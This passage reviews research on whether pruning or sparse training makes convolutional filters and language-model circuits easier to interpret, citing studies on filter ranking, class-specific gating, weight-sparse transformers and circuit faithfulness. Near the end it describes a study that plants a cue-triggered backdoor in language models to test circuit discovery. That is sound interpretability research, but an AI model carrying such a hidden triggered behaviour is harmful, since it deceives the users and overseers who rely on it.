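The filters that remain after pruning depend heavily on how the engineer ranks them. In *Efficient CNNs in computer vision from an explanatory perspective*, López-González, Besada-Portas and colleagues compared two rankings on the first layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. The first used the size of the weights connecting each filter to the next layer, and the filters it kept covered nearly all of the layer's main features. The second also used how much each filter's response varied. It favoured colour over edges and lost most of the main features.

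Accuracy may not show which ranking of filters is better. *Recovering from Random Pruning* reports that, after finetuning, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 recovered as well from losing random filters as from losing filters ranked as unimportant.

The one exception in *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018) was the first four layers of VGG-16, where pruning by weight size initially did less damage. In GoogLeNet, Von Rad and Seuffert found that random pruning worked well for input channels but not for whole filters. If random pruning works in a given network, an engineer could remove the filters that people find hardest to interpret and lose little accuracy.

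In *Concept-Aware Pruning via Disentangled Subspaces for Robust Convolutional Networks* (2026), Danek and Ramaswamy pruned whole filters from VGG-16 after a person had identified a concept that the network should not use. For example, some ImageNet photographs of cartons have watermarks, and a network can learn to treat a watermark as evidence of a carton. Their method finds combinations of filters that represent such concepts, blocks the unwanted one, and then removes the filters that contribute least to the decision.

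When the task was to tell cartons from dugongs (sea mammals), the resulting network made fewer mistakes on watermarked dugong pictures than a network pruned in the ordinary way. There was no clear improvement when the task was to tell crates from packets, which look more alike. Danek and Ramaswamy measured accuracy but did not test whether the remaining filters were easier to interpret.

Other recent work on whole filters also does not answer that question. In *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations* (2025), Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues pruned networks that label street scenes and rooms and estimate distances in them, then tested whether heat maps still identified the regions that mattered to the network. When they pruned whole filters, the maps stayed about as faithful at moderate levels of pruning but became less faithful at high levels, where the networks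 also performed worse. They used a different network for each pruning method, so the results cannot show whether removing filters is better or worse than removing weights. *Dissecting deep models* (2026) removes filters from medical-image networks to explain the original networks, and warns that removal can exaggerate or suppress features.

There is therefore very little direct evidence on whether pruning whole filters makes the remaining ones easier to understand. Von Rad and Seuffert's average scores for one network come closest to testing this, but they rely on a measure that also gives high scores to networks that perform no better than chance.

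The most encouraging result comes from much smaller networks that draw pictures instead of classifying them. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained each network to produce a single image, such as a skull, by calculating the colour at every position. They compared the response maps of neurons in the same layer, randomly deleted one neuron from each pair whose maps were nearly identical, retrained the network and repeated these steps. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and many of the remaining neurons produced clear, symmetrical patterns.

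To measure the change, Do and colleagues altered each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the answer was yes. Three other pruning methods scored zero at the same network size. Removing near-duplicates scored at least 0.05 on every picture, and more with better training methods. Which connections remained mattered more than how many. But the score measures how well a picture survives small changes, not whether a person can understand the neurons. A network that no longer drew a recognisable skull after pruning would also score zero, however clear its neurons were.

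## Does training for sparsity work better than pruning?

Pruning may fail to simplify a network because it comes too late. By the end of ordinary training, a network may have spread its evidence for wheels over a dozen filters, each of which also responds to other things. If pruning removes eight of them, the remaining four still respond to those other things. A network trained with a sparsity limit from the start might instead learn to detect wheels with a single filter.

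The opposite could also happen, since a shortage of filters can lead a network to learn a single filter that responds to either stripes or wheels, which is the kind the Lasso tends to select. The evidence is hard to interpret because several methods also restrict what each filter should respond to, and any improvement may come from that restriction rather than from sparsity.

*DessiLBI* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tried sparsity without such a requirement. The method trains an ordinary set of weights alongside a sparse copy that starts at zero. A group Lasso penalty on the copy lets important filters become nonzero early and others late or never, and another term keeps the two sets close. ResNet-18 reached 70.6% accuracy on ImageNet this way, compared with 69.8% for standard training. In its first layer, the filters with the largest weights responded mostly to texture and shape, while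 colour filters had small weights, much as Abbasi-Asl and Yu found in AlexNet. Most of the textures had no obvious meaning. The paper shows pictures of the filters but does not score their interpretability.

### One filter for each class

In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to train each filter in the last convolutional layer to respond to only one class, or a few. Their network learns a table of gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, with a row for each class and a column for each filter. In some training passes, the network multiplies each filter's feature map by that filter's gate for the image's true class. If a filter's gate is 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, the final layer then receives the filter's response to cat photographs and zeros for all others.

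In its simplest form, the quantity to minimise is

E + λ₁E_G + λ₂ max(0, ‖G‖₁ − g)

where E is the ordinary prediction error, E_G is the error with the gates in place, ‖G‖₁ is the sum of all the gates, and g is the sum that the designer allows without penalty. After each update, the algorithm rescales every filter's gates so that the largest is 1. The sum therefore cannot fall below the number of filters, and it reaches that minimum when each filter serves exactly one class.

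The gates block most filters, so a pass with gates corrects the weights only weakly, and the error from the ungated pass would dominate if training combined the two. Liang and colleagues therefore alternate between them. On CIFAR-10, they use the gates in one epoch out of three and train the network normally in the other two. The finished network runs without gates because the gates depend on knowing each image's correct label.

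Accuracy rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 91.7% to 91.9%, and on six animal classes from PASCAL VOC, from 84.5% to 85.2%. On ImageNet it fell from 69.8% to 67.8%. This may be because the ImageNet network had only 512 filters for 1,000 classes, and its gates added up to about 820, less than one full gate per class.

To measure class-specificity, Liang and colleagues calculated how much a filter's average response reveals about whether an image belongs to the filter's best-matching class. This measure, averaged over filters, rose from 0.112 to 0.160 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.551 to 0.626 on ImageNet. When they removed the filters assigned to planes, the CIFAR-10 network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network could still recognise planes after losing the 10% of filters that responded most strongly to them.

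Single filters also became better at locating objects. For cats, the average overlap between a filter's strong responses and the animal rose from 0.38 to 0.47. However, the two networks kept different layers fixed during finetuning, and the gated passes used a learning rate 100 times higher, so either difference could have contributed to the rise.

This method keeps all of the filters but makes the table that links them to classes sparse. Because the table's rows are human categories, the sparsity penalty also pushes filters toward human meanings, though only loosely. A "cat" filter might respond to ears, fur or the sofas on which people photograph cats, so a reader learns little more from its label than from the network's answer. A fur filter that responded to both cats and dogs might be more informative, but the penalty discourages it.

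### One filter for each part

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2018) tried to make each filter in the last layers respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head. They did not reduce the number of filters or use labels for parts.

Their method finds the strongest response in a feature map and compares the map with a template centred on that point. In an 8-by-8 map, the template's value is τ at the centre, τ/2 one step away, zero at two steps, −τ/2 at three and −τ at four or more. The fit is calculated by multiplying each response by the template value at the same position and adding the results. A filter that responds with strength 1 to a cat's head and nothing else has a fit of τ. If it also responds with strength 1 to a leg at least four steps away, the fit drops to zero. For images outside the filter's category, the template is negative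 everywhere, so any response lowers the fit. The training loss is lower for filters whose maps clearly match one template.

The part score in the table is the share of images in which a filter's strong responses overlap enough with the part it matches best, averaged over filters. Location drift measures how much the distance between a filter's strongest response and landmarks such as the head varies across images, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. Each network learned to recognise one kind of animal, and the two measures come from different sets of photographs.

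| Network | Part score, ordinary | Part score, new loss | Location drift, ordinary | Location drift, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 0.146 | 0.091 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.147 | 0.090 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.145 | 0.090 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.144 | 0.085 |

The part score probably overstates the method's benefit. The new networks also use the template as a mask, which removes responses two or more steps from the strongest one, and Zhang and colleagues scored the maps after masking. Masking an ordinary network's maps might raise its score too. The drift measure is fairer because it depends only on the position of the strongest response, which the mask doesn't move. Drift fell by more than a third in every network.

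The new loss lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points when a network was trained to recognise one kind of animal. With several kinds, it raised accuracy by 0.5 to 8 points, although Zhang and colleagues expect accuracy to fall slightly with a large number of categories. Most of the filters came to respond to heads. A reader could name many of them, but might find that they all respond to much the same thing.

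According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025), a successor called ICCNN loosens the requirement by letting filters represent both object parts and image regions without a definite structure.

### Language models with few connections

Much of the recent evidence about sparse training comes from language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. In effect, they pruned throughout training instead of after it. With so few nonzero weights, each neuron has only a few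 input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it, again with all other nodes held at their average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well, as measured by pretraining loss.

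Gao and colleagues measure circuit size mainly by the number of connections, which can be misleading. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang found that circuits in pruned vision transformers had far fewer weights but no fewer nodes. A later replication of Gao and colleagues' work counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. So the advantage of sparse training is probably not just that circuits have fewer weights.

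The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and a later step copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The complete model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability.

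Researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over nodes that also did other things. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. In late 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described it as difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

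Vision filters might benefit in the same way, but this is conjecture. The nearest equivalent would be a network in which each filter takes input from only a few of the previous layer's feature maps. Even if such a network were easier to interpret, that would not clearly support a short list of filters. When Gao and colleagues made the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became more capable and easier to interpret. This suggests using many units with few connections each, whereas Lemhadri and colleagues wanted fewer units.

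### Small circuits that mislead

Drori (2026) did the replication in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* and questioned whether the circuits show what the models actually do. Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and searched for circuits in much the same way. One task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach" with the right pronoun, and the circuit for it had about ten nodes. Drori then changed the task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time.

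Some nodes also changed roles when the search removed the rest of the model. One node responded positively to male names in the complete model but negatively to female names in the circuit. A node in another circuit identified questions only after the removal.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two names in the search examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could predict the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method. Of 100 searches, 77 produced a sufficiently accurate circuit, but many of these circuits used the second method and failed when both names had the same gender.

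Drori concludes that the results reflect a flaw in the search and provide little evidence about sparse training itself. Drori set removed nodes to zero rather than to their average values because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes.

One commenter on the post had usually found that averages gave smaller circuits, but considered the evidence about changing roles very clear. Another had seen the same problem elsewhere. A search that can switch off any nodes can remove those that normally cancel each other out, and so produce almost any result. This commenter suggested testing a circuit by switching off whichever nodes outside it would do the most damage. A circuit that still works is a more credible explanation of the model. Gao and colleagues' prediction about long lists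 is also good evidence for that particular circuit, because they tested the prediction on the complete model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studies single weights rather than circuits. The researchers set one weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies. A rule is good if this recovers most of the lost performance, restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply recovers little, and the rule also works on new text.

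By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model were reliably interpretable, compared with 1.5% in Drori's dense model, which has the same architecture, and 0.4% in another dense model. Sparse models have more weights with larger effects, which may be easier to describe, but they also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size. Sparse training therefore seems to have a benefit that doesn't depend on the disputed search. Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in every model failed the test, and for those that passed, a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does.

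### Dividing an image network into clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, applied a different constraint to image classifiers as well as language models. They divide a layer into clusters of units and measure how much of its connection strength stays within them:

C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

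With two clusters, random weights give a C of about 0.5, and the best division found in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached only 0.6. The researchers then trained networks to minimise the prediction error minus λC, which weakens connections between clusters. They assigned units arbitrarily to four clusters, and the loss did not specify what any cluster should do.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) had already shown that training could make simple networks easier to divide with little loss of accuracy. Golechha and colleagues also tested what the clusters did by running the CIFAR-10 network with only one cluster switched on or only one switched off. One cluster could recognise trucks by itself, and the network failed on trucks without it. Another handled ships and helped with planes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front. But the clusters of an ordinary network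 also specialised in particular classes, so the new training had not caused this.

The circuits for CIFAR-10 classes became smaller, but the constraint itself may explain part of the reduction. If four equal clusters no longer interact, a circuit confined to one of them can use at most a sixteenth of the weights in a layer. An earlier version of the work, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), described the clusters' circuits as "different, disjoint, and smaller". The later comparison with ordinary networks supports "smaller" but does not suggest that the training made clusters more specialised.

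### Separating sparsity from meaning

Two recent studies of language models come closer to isolating the effect of sparsity. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each hidden layer to be active at a time. They did not specify what any neuron should represent. To score a neuron, they had a language model describe it from the passages that activated it most, then use the description to predict which of 20 new passages activated it.

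| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.500 |
| Dense, equally good at prediction | 0.605 |
| Dense, equally wide | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 0.866 |

The equally wide dense model scored much worse, so greater width cannot explain the sparse model's score. The test may be easier for neurons that rarely respond, since the passages that activate them are likely to differ more from those that don't. Still, the result is direct evidence that activation sparsity can make units clearer without labels.

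The other study, *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), compared sparse and dense versions of small sets of extra weights that gave existing language models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers. Both versions had the same size, position and training data, and the sparse version had a smaller circuit in all 30 pairs. Removing a random set of the sparse version's units, equal in size to its circuit, usually left the backdoor working, so the small circuit was specific to the behaviour.

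Sparse training may be less necessary than these results suggest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that the neurons of ordinary language models already give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders.

A similar comparison for vision would need at least five versions of the same convolutional network:

| Version | Limit on the number of filters | Demand on meaning |
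|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | From the start of training | None |
| 3 | By pruning after training, then retraining | None |
| 4 | None | One object part per filter |
| 5 | From the start of training | One object part per filter |

Versions 2, 3 and 5 should end with the same number of filters, and all five should use the same images and total amount of training. Researchers would repeat each version from several random starting points and compare networks of similar accuracy. They should also train a network with the smaller number of filters from the start, to check whether selecting filters has any effect beyond that of using a narrower network.

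The part score rewards exactly what the training loss encourages, so it should not be the test of interpretability. Zimmermann and colleagues' test with two new photographs would be suitable if it included moderate responses. For circuits, researchers could use the stricter test with an opponent.

If version 2 beat version 3, the timing of the constraint would matter, as the hypothesis predicts. If version 4 did much better than version 1 but version 2 did not, the demand on meaning would explain the improvement. Liang and colleagues' method needs an extra control, because its sparsity and its meaning come from the same table. Researchers could assign the training images to random groups and let the gates depend on the group instead of the class. The gates would be just as sparse but have no human meaning, so any improvement that remained could not come from the class labels.
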